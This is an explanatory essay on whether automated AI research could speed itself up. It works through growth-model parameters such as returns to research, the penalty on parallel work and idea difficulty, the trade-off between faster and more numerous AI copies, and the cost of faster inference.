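# How parallel research and the use of efficiency gains change the threshold for self-accelerating AI research

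## When does AI research speed itself up?

AI systems now do part of the work of building AI systems. They write and debug code, generate training data and run experiments. Better systems can take on more of this work, which then produces still better systems. Economists and AI researchers have tried to work out whether this feedback loop would make progress faster and faster, or whether progress would slow down anyway as the easy improvements run out.

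The feedback loop is partly in place. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI carried out 1% of the research and development work while people supervised it only at a high level, and by August that share had reached 26%.

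Feedback can run through both hardware and software. New chips and data centers take years, while a better training method or a more efficient model can be used in research almost at once. Many models therefore cover only software. They hold the stock of chips fixed, assume AI does all the research, and test whether software progress accelerates. If it does, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Fixing the hardware makes the test harder to pass, since real companies will keep buying chips. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, calls the assumption conservative for this reason.

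Research meets the threshold for acceleration when each improvement arrives sooner than the one before, so a single large jump in speed is not enough. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. Such a jump would speed research up, perhaps enormously, but it would happen only once.

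### The law of motion

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised for whole economies. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, wanted to repair a bad prediction. Growth models of the time implied that more researchers should mean permanently faster growth, and the record of the industrialized economies did not fit. Jones's version makes new ideas harder to find as old ones accumulate. Applied to AI software, it reads:

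dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the software level, meaning the quality of AI algorithms, data and training methods, regardless of the amount of hardware. The left side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A rises. R is research input, the total effort going into improving software at a given time, and δ is a constant that sets how much a unit of effort achieves.

The exponent λ is the parallelism penalty. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. At λ = 0.6, it multiplies the speed by only about 1.5 (2^0.6), because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect, a term the philosopher Toby Ord also uses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

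Idea difficulty, β, is easier to read after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed of improvement into a proportional growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

With a fixed research staff, every doubling of software now divides the growth rate by 2^β. At β = 0.4 that is a division by 1.32, so progress continues at about 76% of its former pace, and the next doubling cuts it again by the same proportion. A constant staff therefore always slows down. (The economists' name here is the fishing-out effect: the easy fish go first.)

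Software can grow at a steady rate only if research input grows too. R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, so λ times the growth rate of research input must equal β times the growth rate of software. Software therefore grows λ/β times as fast as research input. This ratio is the return to research, r, which is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

The ratio is useful because we can roughly estimate it from historical data. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) propose dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Existing estimates fall on both sides of 1, from Epoch AI's 0.83 for a chess engine to the 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues cite for three subfields of AI research.

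### Why the threshold is 1

So far research input has come from outside the equation. The loop closes when AI does all the research, because R then depends on A. The simplest assumption is

R = C·A

where C is the fixed stock of hardware. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into the growth equation gives

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

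Progress accelerates if λ exceeds β, or equivalently if r = λ/β exceeds 1. For example, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling of software doubles the number of copies, which multiplies the pace of progress by 1.52. Ideas also become harder to find, which divides the pace by 1.32, so the pace rises by about 15% with each doubling. If β is 0.8 instead, the pace is divided by 1.74 and falls by about 13% with each doubling. When r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and software grows exponentially. When r is below 1, the growth rate falls as software improves, which much of the literature calls a fizzle.

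Above the threshold, the equation implies that A reaches infinity after a time of 1/((λ−β)·g), where g is the initial growth rate. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Physical limits would intervene, and Ord shows that the equation's vertical asymptote also requires the time around the feedback loop to shrink towards zero. A weaker claim is more credible, namely that growth rates rise when r is above 1, for as long as the equation remains a fair description.

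Here r always means λ/β, the return to research, but Ord uses r for the whole exponent on A once the loop has closed, 1 + λ − β. Both quantities have a critical value of 1, since each exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. They therefore place a case on the same side of the threshold, but at different distances from it. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the return to research is 2, while Ord's r is 1.3.

### Papers and doublings

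Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the loop with small numbers in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. In their example, all progress comes from writing papers. One AI researcher starts out writing one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same hardware runs two AI researchers, then four after the next doubling, and so on.

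Whether research speeds up depends on how many more papers each doubling needs than the last. Suppose each doubling needs three times as many. The second takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third takes 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Because the work triples while the workforce only doubles, each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before. Now suppose each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the number of papers needed, so each doubling takes 75% as long as the last.

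| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed, if they triple | Months | Papers needed, if they rise 1.5 times | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.84 |

In the accelerating case, the doubling times of 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … months add up to eight months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into that time. At the threshold, the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time. Two researchers then write four papers, four write eight, and every doubling takes two months.

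The example fits the law of motion with λ = 1, because two AI researchers write twice as many papers as one. Each doubling then takes 2^β times as many papers as the one before. If the number of papers triples each time, β is about 1.58 and r is about 0.63. If it grows by a factor of 1.5, β is about 0.58 and r is about 1.71.

Progress that fizzles can still be fast at first. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month, as Forethought assumes for illustration, then with r = 0.7 the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. With r = 0.9 and a first doubling in three days, the first year would bring 30 doublings, roughly five years of progress at the pace Forethought assumed for 2025. With r = 3 and a first doubling of a month, the next four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. So r determines whether progress speeds up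 or slows down, but how much happens in the first year also depends heavily on the starting pace.

### What the simple loop assumes

The threshold of 1 for r comes from R = C·A, which assumes that doubling software doubles research input. If a doubling of software brought only half a doubling of research input, the exponent on A would be λ/2 − β, and r would have to exceed 2. If it brought two doublings, r would only have to exceed 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition, in which the product of three terms must exceed 1. The terms are the return to research, how strongly research effort responds to AI capabilities, and how strongly capabilities respond to algorithmic efficiency. R = C·A assumes that the last two multiply to 1.

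This assumes that every gain is used to run extra copies. The AI researchers in the papers example never get faster or smarter, only cheaper to run. Ord points out that such a model describes an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labor explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also research how to become more intelligent and would presumably do so where that helped more. A gain that makes each copy faster or more capable may add more or less to research than an extra copy would, and the threshold shifts accordingly.

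Outside the example, Forethought deals with this by defining a doubling of software as any improvement that helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. This keeps the threshold at 1 by definition but makes r harder to measure, because the historical data come in other units. Epoch AI's figures for computer vision track training efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level. Its figures for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, track how little experience the system needs. Epoch AI warns that neither exactly matches what the simple loop requires, so an estimate of r above 1 in those fields does not settle whether AI research would speed itself up.

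The loop also treats copies as equal to human researchers. If it took ten copies to do the work of one person, progress would be slower at every point, as if the hardware were a tenth as large, but λ − β and the threshold would stay the same. Forethought considers a much larger discount, in which early systems need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, and expects efficiency gains to shrink it. The threshold does change if there are some research tasks that AI cannot do however many copies run. It can also change if many copies work together better or worse than many people do, because the available values of λ and β describe people. Cunningham and colleagues make the corresponding assumption explicitly. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into a single quantity of research effort, so that they can use data on past human research to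 predict automated research.

Finally, R = C·A includes only thinking, but AI research also uses computation for experiments. On fixed hardware, the computation available for experiments does not automatically grow when each AI copy needs less computation to run. Epoch AI concedes that if software progress does little to reduce the computation experiments need, the simple model overstates the case for acceleration. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed and say much depends on whether useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs or whether researchers can learn enough from small ones. If experiments must grow in step, an r above 1 would not be enough for AI research to keep speeding itself up.

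## Does the penalty on parallel work raise the threshold?

If idea difficulty stays fixed, a penalty on parallel work makes the feedback loop harder to sustain, because a doubling of AI copies brings less progress. When β = 0.8 and there is no penalty (λ = 1), r is 1.25, and each doubling of software raises the pace of progress by 15%. If λ is 0.6, doubling the workforce speeds research up by only about half. Then r is 0.75, and each doubling of software cuts the pace by 13%, which is the fizzling case from the simple loop. The threshold on r is 1 in both cases, but the penalty lowers r from above the threshold to below it.

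The weak point is the assumption that β stays fixed when λ changes. Researchers infer β, which measures idea difficulty, from records of how much effort went into a field and how much progress came out. The people in those records were already duplicating each other's work, so a different estimate of λ requires a different estimate of β to fit the same records.

### What a measured r already contains

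When growth is steady, software grows λ/β times as fast as research input, so the two growth rates are enough to find r:

r = λ/β = (growth rate of software) / (growth rate of research input)

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to estimate such equations, calls this division of growth rates the naive method. Because λ does not appear on the right-hand side, someone who can count researchers and measure software progress can work out r without knowing the size of the penalty on parallel work.

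Suppose the number of researchers in a field doubles every 18 months and its software doubles every 12 months. Then r, the ratio of λ to β, is 1.5. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.67 fits this history, but so do 0.6 with 0.4 and 0.3 with 0.2. A low λ means a severe penalty on parallel work, so the growing staff added little. Since software still doubled every 12 months, ideas cannot have been getting harder to find very quickly, which means β is low too.

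This makes it easy to count the penalty twice. The 1.5 from the headcounts came from people who were already working in parallel, so it already includes whatever they lost by doing so. Multiplying it by 0.6 because parallel research is inefficient applies the penalty again, which gives 0.9 and changes the predicted outcome from acceleration to a fizzle.

Multiplying by λ would be right if the calculation had counted each doubling of staff as only 0.6 of a doubling of effort. The division would then give 1/β, or 2.5, and multiplying by 0.6 would return it to 1.5, so the result would include the penalty exactly once, as required.

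It is easy to make the same mistake with published values of β. In a 2020 study of whether ideas are getting harder to find, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated β at about 3.1 for the productivity of the US economy. They assumed λ = 1, so their r is about 0.32. Combining their β with a λ of 0.6 would wrongly give an r of 0.19, because if they had assumed λ = 0.6, the same data would have given a β of about 1.9 and r would still have been about 0.32.

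Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) faces this issue in its simulations, which draw r and the exponent on parallel work independently from ranges of plausible values. An appendix considers the objection that the simulations should draw β instead of r because β is more fundamental. Forethought replies that its best evidence is about r. If that evidence points to an r of 2, a simulation that draws a high exponent should also have a high β, or the two values would contradict the evidence. The reply seems right whenever r is estimated from growth rates.

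### Direction and pace

Once measurement has fixed r, β equals λ/r. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, which is the same as

2^(λ(1/r − 1))

Whether each doubling takes more or less time than the last depends only on r, while λ affects the size of the change. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last if λ is 1, but only 1.09 times as long if λ is replaced by 0.3. Forethought uses 0.3 in its examples, which it gets by halving λ = 0.6 because it treats labor as only one of two inputs to research.

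The table extends two cases from the simple loop, r = 0.7 and r = 3. The first doubling takes a month in every row.

| r | Exponent on parallel work | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Next four doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.35 | 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 36, 43, 52, 62 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.09 | 33, 36, 40, 43 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.63 | 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 23, 17, 13, 10 |
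| 3 | 0.3 | 0.87 | 26, 23, 20, 17 |

A heavier penalty pulls both cases towards steady growth. Oddly, this means that below the threshold a heavier penalty gives more progress. At r = 0.7, software completes eight doublings in the first year (a 256-fold improvement) with an exponent of 0.3, but only five (a 32-fold improvement) with an exponent of 1.

Above the threshold, the heavier penalty delays the acceleration. At r = 2.5 with an exponent of 0.3, Forethought calculates that each doubling of software produces 0.18 doublings in the pace of progress, so software has to double between five and six times before the pace doubles. With an exponent of 1, fewer than two doublings of software would be enough.

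These comparisons give every case the same starting pace, but the penalty also affects that pace. Forethought imagines full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each of which also thinks faster. Ignoring the faster thinking, 30 times as many researchers would make progress 30 times as fast with no penalty, 7.7 times as fast with an exponent of 0.6, and 2.8 times as fast with an exponent of 0.3. So a heavy penalty on parallel work means a smaller jump when AI takes over the research and more gradual change afterwards, whether r makes progress speed up or slow down.

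### When AI teams divide work differently from people

This argument assumes that the same exponent, λ, describes both past human teams and future AI teams. If their exponents differ, λ no longer cancels out.

Write λ for the human teams that produced the historical record and λ' for the AI teams that take over. The record gives r = λ/β, so β = λ/r. Once AI does the research on fixed hardware, the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(λ'−β). Progress accelerates if λ' exceeds β, and putting in the value of β gives the condition

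r > λ/λ'

The penalty does move the threshold if it differs between human and AI teams. Suppose human teams had λ = 0.6. Measured r has to exceed 1.5 if AI teams lose more to duplication as they grow (λ' = 0.4), but only 0.75 if they lose less (λ' = 0.8). A field with a measured r of 1.25 has a β of 0.48. Each doubling of its software lowers the pace of progress by 5% if λ' = 0.4, and raises it by 9% if λ' = 0.6 or 25% if λ' = 0.8.

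The penalty on parallel work raises the threshold only if waste grows faster with team size than it did among people, which changes the exponent. A constant loss at every team size, like a constant discount on each copy, only slows progress.

The penalty on parallel work could be larger or smaller for AI copies than for human researchers. Copies of one model have had the same training, so they may well try the same ideas and overlook the same mistakes, while people have had different educations. But a copy can share its complete working notes in seconds, and copies inside one company have no reason to hide results from each other. Human researchers at rival companies often repeat work because they cannot see what the others have done.

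Team size alone could also make λ' smaller than λ, because the exponent may well fall as teams grow. If it were 0.4 all the way from one researcher to a thousand, the thousand would make progress only 16 times as fast as the one, which is hard to believe. Between a hundred researchers and a thousand, the same exponent implies a speedup of 2.5, which is quite believable.

The historical record covers the growth of human teams, while AI teams might start around the size where that record ends and then grow a thousandfold. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, make the broader point that Jones had in mind economies where research input and productivity grow by a few percent a year, while modelers now apply the equation to inputs that would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. In the extreme case where extra researchers add nothing, λ' is zero and no value of r is high enough.

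### Direct estimates of λ

In principle, researchers could tell the two exponents apart because they act at different times. If a field's staff doubled overnight, its software would not yet have changed and its ideas would be no harder to find. The immediate jump in the pace of progress would therefore measure λ. A jump of 52% would mean λ is 0.6, and a jump of 100% would mean it is 1. The slowdown over the following years would measure β. Under steady growth, effort and software rise together, so their effects can't be separated this way.

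Erdil and colleagues show how hard it can be to separate λ from β, using Bloom's data on US researchers and productivity from 1948 to 2014. The two series have a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 years of data provide only as much information for separating the two parameters as about three independent observations would.

The best fit puts λ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, six gave a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress. The estimate of the ratio r is much steadier, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.056 when the negative cases are excluded. A more serious problem is that the data cannot rule out, at conventional levels of significance, that λ is zero, so the belief that growing research effort drove US productivity has to rest on other grounds.

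Chess software offers a better test. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, record how much each version improves and publish how many tests their shared testing platform completes each day. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of the engine's efficiency and took the number of tests as research input. The number of tests did not simply rise in step with efficiency, so they could estimate the exponents separately. They found a λ of 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, and a β of 0.48.

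This is the best direct estimate of λ for software, and it implies a heavier penalty than forecasters of AI progress usually assume. However, it measures input in tests rather than people, which makes it harder to apply to teams of researchers. If the developers double the number of tests, they may just be checking the same proposals more thoroughly. The estimate could then reflect diminishing returns to testing as much as people duplicating each other's work. Volunteers may also do more when the project is going well, so that progress affects effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this and did not find one.

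The chess data also show when the naive method fails. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, so dividing the two gives an r of 2.4, whereas the full estimate is 0.83. Even a team that never grows makes progress, at a declining rate, so dividing its progress by its growth in effort would give an infinite r. Whenever growth is not steady, the division attributes to growing effort some progress that the old level of effort would have produced anyway. Erdil and colleagues show that this error disappears if λ is large enough and can be serious if λ is small. So although measured r already contains the penalty, an analyst with unsteady data needs λ to measure r properly.

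Outside chess, there is little evidence about λ. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two older fields of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate per field, which they combined with loose starting assumptions. Their median estimates of λ run from 1.26 to 2.14, but the range for computer vision is 0.29 to 6.0. Ho and Whitfill regard values above 1 as unrealistic, because they would mean that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. The high estimates more likely reflect how little the data constrain λ.

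Economists have estimated λ, the exponent on research labor, for decades, usually at the level of whole countries. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects estimates that are mostly between 0.1 and 0.5, though one study reaches 0.85 in some versions. Several of these studies use patents to measure research output. Patent counts can shift when the law changes, even if research does not, and Erdil and colleagues warn that data of this kind can make λ look too low.

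The values in common use are rather high compared with this evidence. Bloom and colleagues assume a value of 1. Forethought's middle value is 0.6, and it ranks this parameter as the least important of the four in its model. Other forecasters use values such as 0.7 or 0.75, which they tend to take from earlier models rather than measure.

For a given r, the choice among these last values of λ makes little difference. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 93% as long as the previous one if λ is 0.6, and 92% as long if λ is 0.75. An error in the ratio between λ and λ' would matter far more. All of the estimates describe human research.

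### Estimates of r

If measured r already includes the human penalty, whether automated research accelerates depends mostly on the value of r. The table gives Erdil and colleagues' estimates of r for software. The last column is 1/r, the smallest ratio of λ' to λ at which automated research in that field would accelerate under the simple loop.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty | λ'/λ needed for acceleration |
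|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | above 1.21 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimization) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | above 0.93 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | above 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | above 0.63 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | above 0.28 |

The ranges are 90% intervals, and only the one for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. The central estimate for computer vision would still be above the threshold if extra duplication among AI researchers made λ' almost 30% lower than λ. The chess estimate points to a fizzle unless AI teams share work noticeably better than the people did.

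Epoch AI gives the chess estimate more weight than the others because its data are the best. In the other four fields, each estimate combines one published rate of software improvement with a count of people publishing on the subject. For computer vision, software efficiency doubled every nine months, and the naive estimate of 1.45 implies that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months. With one observation per field, nobody can check whether the law of motion fits that field.

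Ho and Whitfill separately estimate r for language modeling, the field that matters most for AI research today, in two ways. The first uses counts of papers, as before, and gives a central estimate above 1. This is higher than the estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning, but the ranges are wide and overlap.

The second estimate uses figures from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. Each year, staff grew by a factor of about 2.3 and spending on computation by about 3.7, while software efficiency across the field improved about threefold. Ho and Whitfill weight computation at two thirds of research input and staff at one third. Dividing the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of research input gives an r of about 0.96. If staff were the only input, r would be 1.3.

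So the choice of input can decide which side of the threshold r falls on, and no choice is clearly right. One difficulty is deciding whose work counts as part of a field. For a chess engine, the relevant effort might be that of the few people who work on the leading engines, or of everyone who writes game-playing programs. When a field is young, the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, and faster input growth means a lower r.

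Ideas also move between fields and organizations. Language models use residual connections, a design feature that owes much to work in computer vision, so a count of language researchers leaves out some of the people responsible for progress. Ho and Whitfill suspect that estimates of r based on a single company's figures are too low, because the company also draws on academic research, where staff and computation have probably grown more slowly. They add that academic ideas may be less useful to the company than they seem, since many may not work at the scale of the largest models.

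Headcounts also weight every researcher equally. Erdil and colleagues point out that the next person to join a field may be less productive than the average person already in it, and dividing spending by wages does not fully solve this problem. Suppose the number of researchers triples in a year and software also improves threefold. Counting heads gives an r of 1, which is the threshold. But if companies had to accept weaker candidates to hire that fast, research input might only double, and the same software improvement would give an r of 1.58.

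This correction adjusts for the quality of the people, not for duplication between them, so applying it doesn't count λ twice. More recent headcounts have the opposite problem. They understate the growth in total effort, because AI systems now do part of the work. An estimate of r that divides by staff growth alone will be too high, because it counts progress that AI systems helped make as the work of people alone.

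## Do faster copies count for more than extra copies?

Thinking faster may avoid the penalty on parallel work. Suppose a project has ten steps, each taking a day and each depending on the result of the one before. A researcher who thinks twice as fast finishes in five days. A second researcher working at ordinary speed hardly helps, because only one step is ready to work on at any time.

According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, extra researchers speed up progress only where the work divides into different tasks that they can do at the same time and then combine. Extra speed helps even when the work can't be divided this way. If every researcher thinks twice as fast, and everything they depend on also runs twice as fast, the pace of progress exactly doubles, because the team is the same size and duplicates the same amount of work. Doubling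 the size of the team instead, at λ = 0.6, multiplies the pace by only 1.52.

### The threshold when copies also get faster

To include speed in the law of motion, split research input into the number of copies, N, and their thinking speed, s. The parallelism penalty applies only to N:

growth rate of A = δ s N^λ A^(−β)

Suppose each doubling of software brings a doublings of copies and b doublings of speed. It may also make each copy smarter, by an amount worth q doublings of copies. N, counted in copies of the original quality, then grows as A^(a+q) and s grows as A^b, so

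growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ(a+q) + b − β)

Progress accelerates if λ(a+q) + b exceeds β. Since a measured r implies β = λ/r, the condition becomes

r > 1/(a + q + b/λ)

The threshold is the familiar 1 if every gain goes to copies (a = 1, b = q = 0), and λ if every gain goes to speed. The table leaves out quality and assumes λ = 0.6. Its last column shows a case with β = 0.8, and therefore r = 0.75, which fizzles in the simple loop.

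| Use of each doubling of software | a | b | Threshold for r | Change in pace per doubling if r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All extra copies | 1 | 0 | 1 | falls 13% |
| Even split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | none |
| All extra speed | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | rises 15% |

In the same equation, doubling the speed doubles the pace of progress. Doubling the pace with copies alone requires N to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2, when λ = 0.6. The factor is 2.4 at λ = 0.8 and 5.7 at λ = 0.4, so the advantage of speed over copies grows as parallel work becomes more wasteful. These figures are derived from the model and depend on its assumption that faster thinking carries no penalty.

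If that assumption holds, putting even a small share of efficiency gains into speed can change the outcome. The chess engine Stockfish has an estimated λ of 0.39 and β of 0.48, which suggest that progress would fizzle out if all the gains went to extra copies. Automated research with the same exponents would accelerate if about 15% of each doubling in efficiency went to speed. But part of Stockfish's measured penalty for parallel work may come from diminishing returns to testing, which faster thinking would not avoid.

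Speed is not enough to make research self-accelerating in every field. When all efficiency gains go to speed, the condition for self-acceleration is that β is below 1. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of β for the US economy, which assumes λ = 1, is 3.1.

If AI teams have their own exponent, λ', separate from the human exponent λ, the threshold for extra copies is λ/λ', as before. For pure speed gains, the threshold stays at λ because the number of AI copies doesn't change. Heavy duplication among AI researchers would therefore be a reason to run fewer, faster copies.

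### Thirty times as many, thirty times as fast

Forethought applies this distinction when it estimates how much research would speed up at the moment of full automation. In its scenario, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and each system thinks 30 times as fast. The number of researchers has an exponent of 0.3, the halved λ, while their speed has an exponent of 0.5, the full weight of labor in research input. The extra researchers therefore multiply the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and the faster thinking by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together they make progress about 15 times as fast.

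Total thinking rises 900-fold whichever way it is counted. If the whole increase came from extra copies, progress would be only 7.7 times as fast (900^0.3). If the number of researchers stayed the same and each thought 900 times as fast, progress would be 30 times as fast (900^0.5).

Forethought's main equation, used in its simulations, instead combines labor and computation into a single research input and then raises that input to the power λ. A 900-fold increase in labor therefore has the same effect whatever the mix of faster copies and extra copies.

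| Change in the workforce | Pace when λ applies only to the number of copies | Pace when λ applies to all research input |
|---|---|---|
| 900 times as many copies | 7.7 times | 7.7 times |
| 30 times as many, each 30 times as fast | 15 times | 7.7 times |
| Same number, each 900 times as fast | 30 times | 7.7 times |

The choice can also change whether progress accelerates. With r = 0.75 and an exponent of 0.3 on extra copies, β is 0.4. If each doubling of software doubles thinking speed, the pace falls by 7% per doubling in the main equation, which counts speed as if it were copies. With an exponent of 0.5 on speed, the pace rises by 7% per doubling instead.

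Forethought's definition of software can reconcile the two, because it converts every improvement into an equally useful increase in copies. At λ = 0.6, a doubling of speed should then count as 1.67 doublings of software, and the main equation would give the right answer. But Forethought doesn't make this conversion separately when it estimates r. It counts faster thinking only as one reason to raise the estimate from 2.8 to about 4, an increase meant to allow for improvements made after a model's initial training. If those improvements greatly increase speed, the increase in r may be too small.

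Interviews with researchers do not settle which version is better. Five AI researchers interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* considered the same thirtyfold increases in number and speed. Forethought reports that their direct guesses for overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Forethought converts that mean into a tenfold speedup of software by assuming that software accounts for half of overall progress. When the researchers estimated each source of speedup separately, the corresponding figure was 28. The calculated 15 lies between these two software figures, and the 7.7 from the main equation is not far below the lower one.

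### Waiting for experiments

Pure speed gains have an exponent of 1 only if everything else in research speeds up too, and experiments may not. For a researcher who thinks 50 times as fast, an eight-hour training run would feel like a 400-hour wait.

Suppose a project spends half its time thinking and half waiting for experiments. Doubling the speed of thought makes the project only 1.33 times as fast, and thinking 30 times as fast makes it 1.94 times as fast. Faster thinking can never make it more than twice as fast. If doubling the number of copies makes a project 1.52 times as fast, doubling the speed of thought helps more than doubling the copies only when waiting takes up less than about 32% of the project's time. That advantage may not last, because a project that starts at 32% waiting is nearly half waiting after one doubling of speed, so the next doubling helps less.

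That comparison assumes that extra copies have enough computing power to run their own experiments, but they may not if the hardware is fixed. Developers could also use some efficiency gains to shorten training runs. And a fast researcher can work on other projects while it waits. Running ten projects at once is parallel work again, although one researcher may duplicate less work than ten would.

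To think about the combined effect, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) compare two imaginary future AI companies in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers, 10 million H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) and a year to work. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 researchers, all as good as the world's hundred best, and 50 years to work, which represents copies that think 50 times as fast. AutomatedCorp has only 200,000 H100s, so both companies use the same total amount of computation.

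Greenblatt and Lifland assume a heavy parallelism penalty, an exponent of roughly 0.3, for a workforce growing from 4,000 to 200,000. The extra workers alone would then make progress 3.2 times as fast. If speed also had its full effect, progress would be about 160 times as fast, before counting any gain from better researchers. Their best guess is around 20 times. The most obvious reason for the difference is that total computation stays the same.

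Their case for a speedup even that large starts with a company that has fewer, slower researchers. SlowCorp gets one week, 800 researchers as good as the median researcher at today's leading companies, and enough chips to use the same total computation as NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of NormalCorp's year or less. They argue that anyone who agrees that fewer, slower researchers would reduce progress this much should expect more, faster researchers to bring a comparable gain.

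The symmetry may not hold. Work may be a serious bottleneck below human speed but stop being one just above it. People also need time to get started, which makes one week worth less than a fiftieth of a year. Greenblatt and Lifland accept this second difference but point out that 50 continuous years might also be worth more than 50 separate years, because researchers would lose less time to starting and switching projects. They see no particular reason for the returns to speed to start falling at human thinking speed. Their argument is a fair challenge to anyone who expects no gain from speed, but it is weak evidence for any specific estimate of that gain.

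### The price of speed on fixed hardware

On fixed hardware, a faster copy takes computing power away from other copies. In Greenblatt and Lifland's example, ten H100s run one AI researcher at 50 times human speed. The same chips could run 50 researchers at human speed. If λ is 0.6, replacing every 50 human-speed copies in the workforce with one copy running 50 times as fast makes progress 4.8 times as fast (50^0.4).

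This one-for-one exchange overstates how much speed can be gained by running fewer copies, and Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge that running AI more slowly is more efficient. A language model writes one token, or fragment of a word, at a time. Each token depends on those before it, and the model has to run its layers in order to produce it. Additional chips can divide the work within a layer, but they then have to exchange results before the next layer can start.

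Memory also limits how fast each copy can run. The chips must read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to produce each token. If the weights take up 100 gigabytes and memory supplies 4,000 gigabytes a second, the chips can read the weights at most 40 times a second, however fast they can calculate. Many copies can share each reading, which can produce one token for every copy in the group. Making each copy faster usually means serving smaller groups or spreading the weights over more chips, and both leave more of the hardware's calculating power unused.

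Market prices give a rough idea of what faster copies cost. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers Claude Fable 5.2 at up to 2.5 times the speed for $16 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens. This is twice the standard price of $8 and $40, according to Franzen (2026), *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lists double the standard rate for faster service, and half the standard rate for Batch and Flex. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises the same speedup of up to 2.5 times.

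At 2.5 times the speed and twice the price per token, one fast copy costs as much per hour as five ordinary copies. With a fixed budget and λ = 0.6, switching the whole workforce to fast mode would multiply the pace of research by 2.5 × (1/5)^0.6, or 0.95, a slight slowdown. The switch would make no difference to the pace at λ = 0.57, and at λ = 0.4 it would speed up research by 31%.

Extra speed cost much more earlier in 2026. When Anthropic introduced fast mode in February, Willison (2026) noted that the same 2.5-fold speedup cost six times the normal price of Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, one fast copy cost as much as 15 ordinary copies, so switching to fast copies would have slowed research even at λ = 0.4. Within nine months, the price of fast mode fell from six times the normal price to twice the normal price, though these figures are for different models.

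Prices are an imperfect guide to what it costs the developer to provide speed, since they include profit and depend on what customers will pay. The advertised 2.5-fold speedup is also a maximum. The version of Anthropic's *Fast mode* written for developers says the gain is mainly in how quickly the model writes, not in how soon it begins to answer. An AI researcher that constantly stops to run a program and read the result would therefore gain less.

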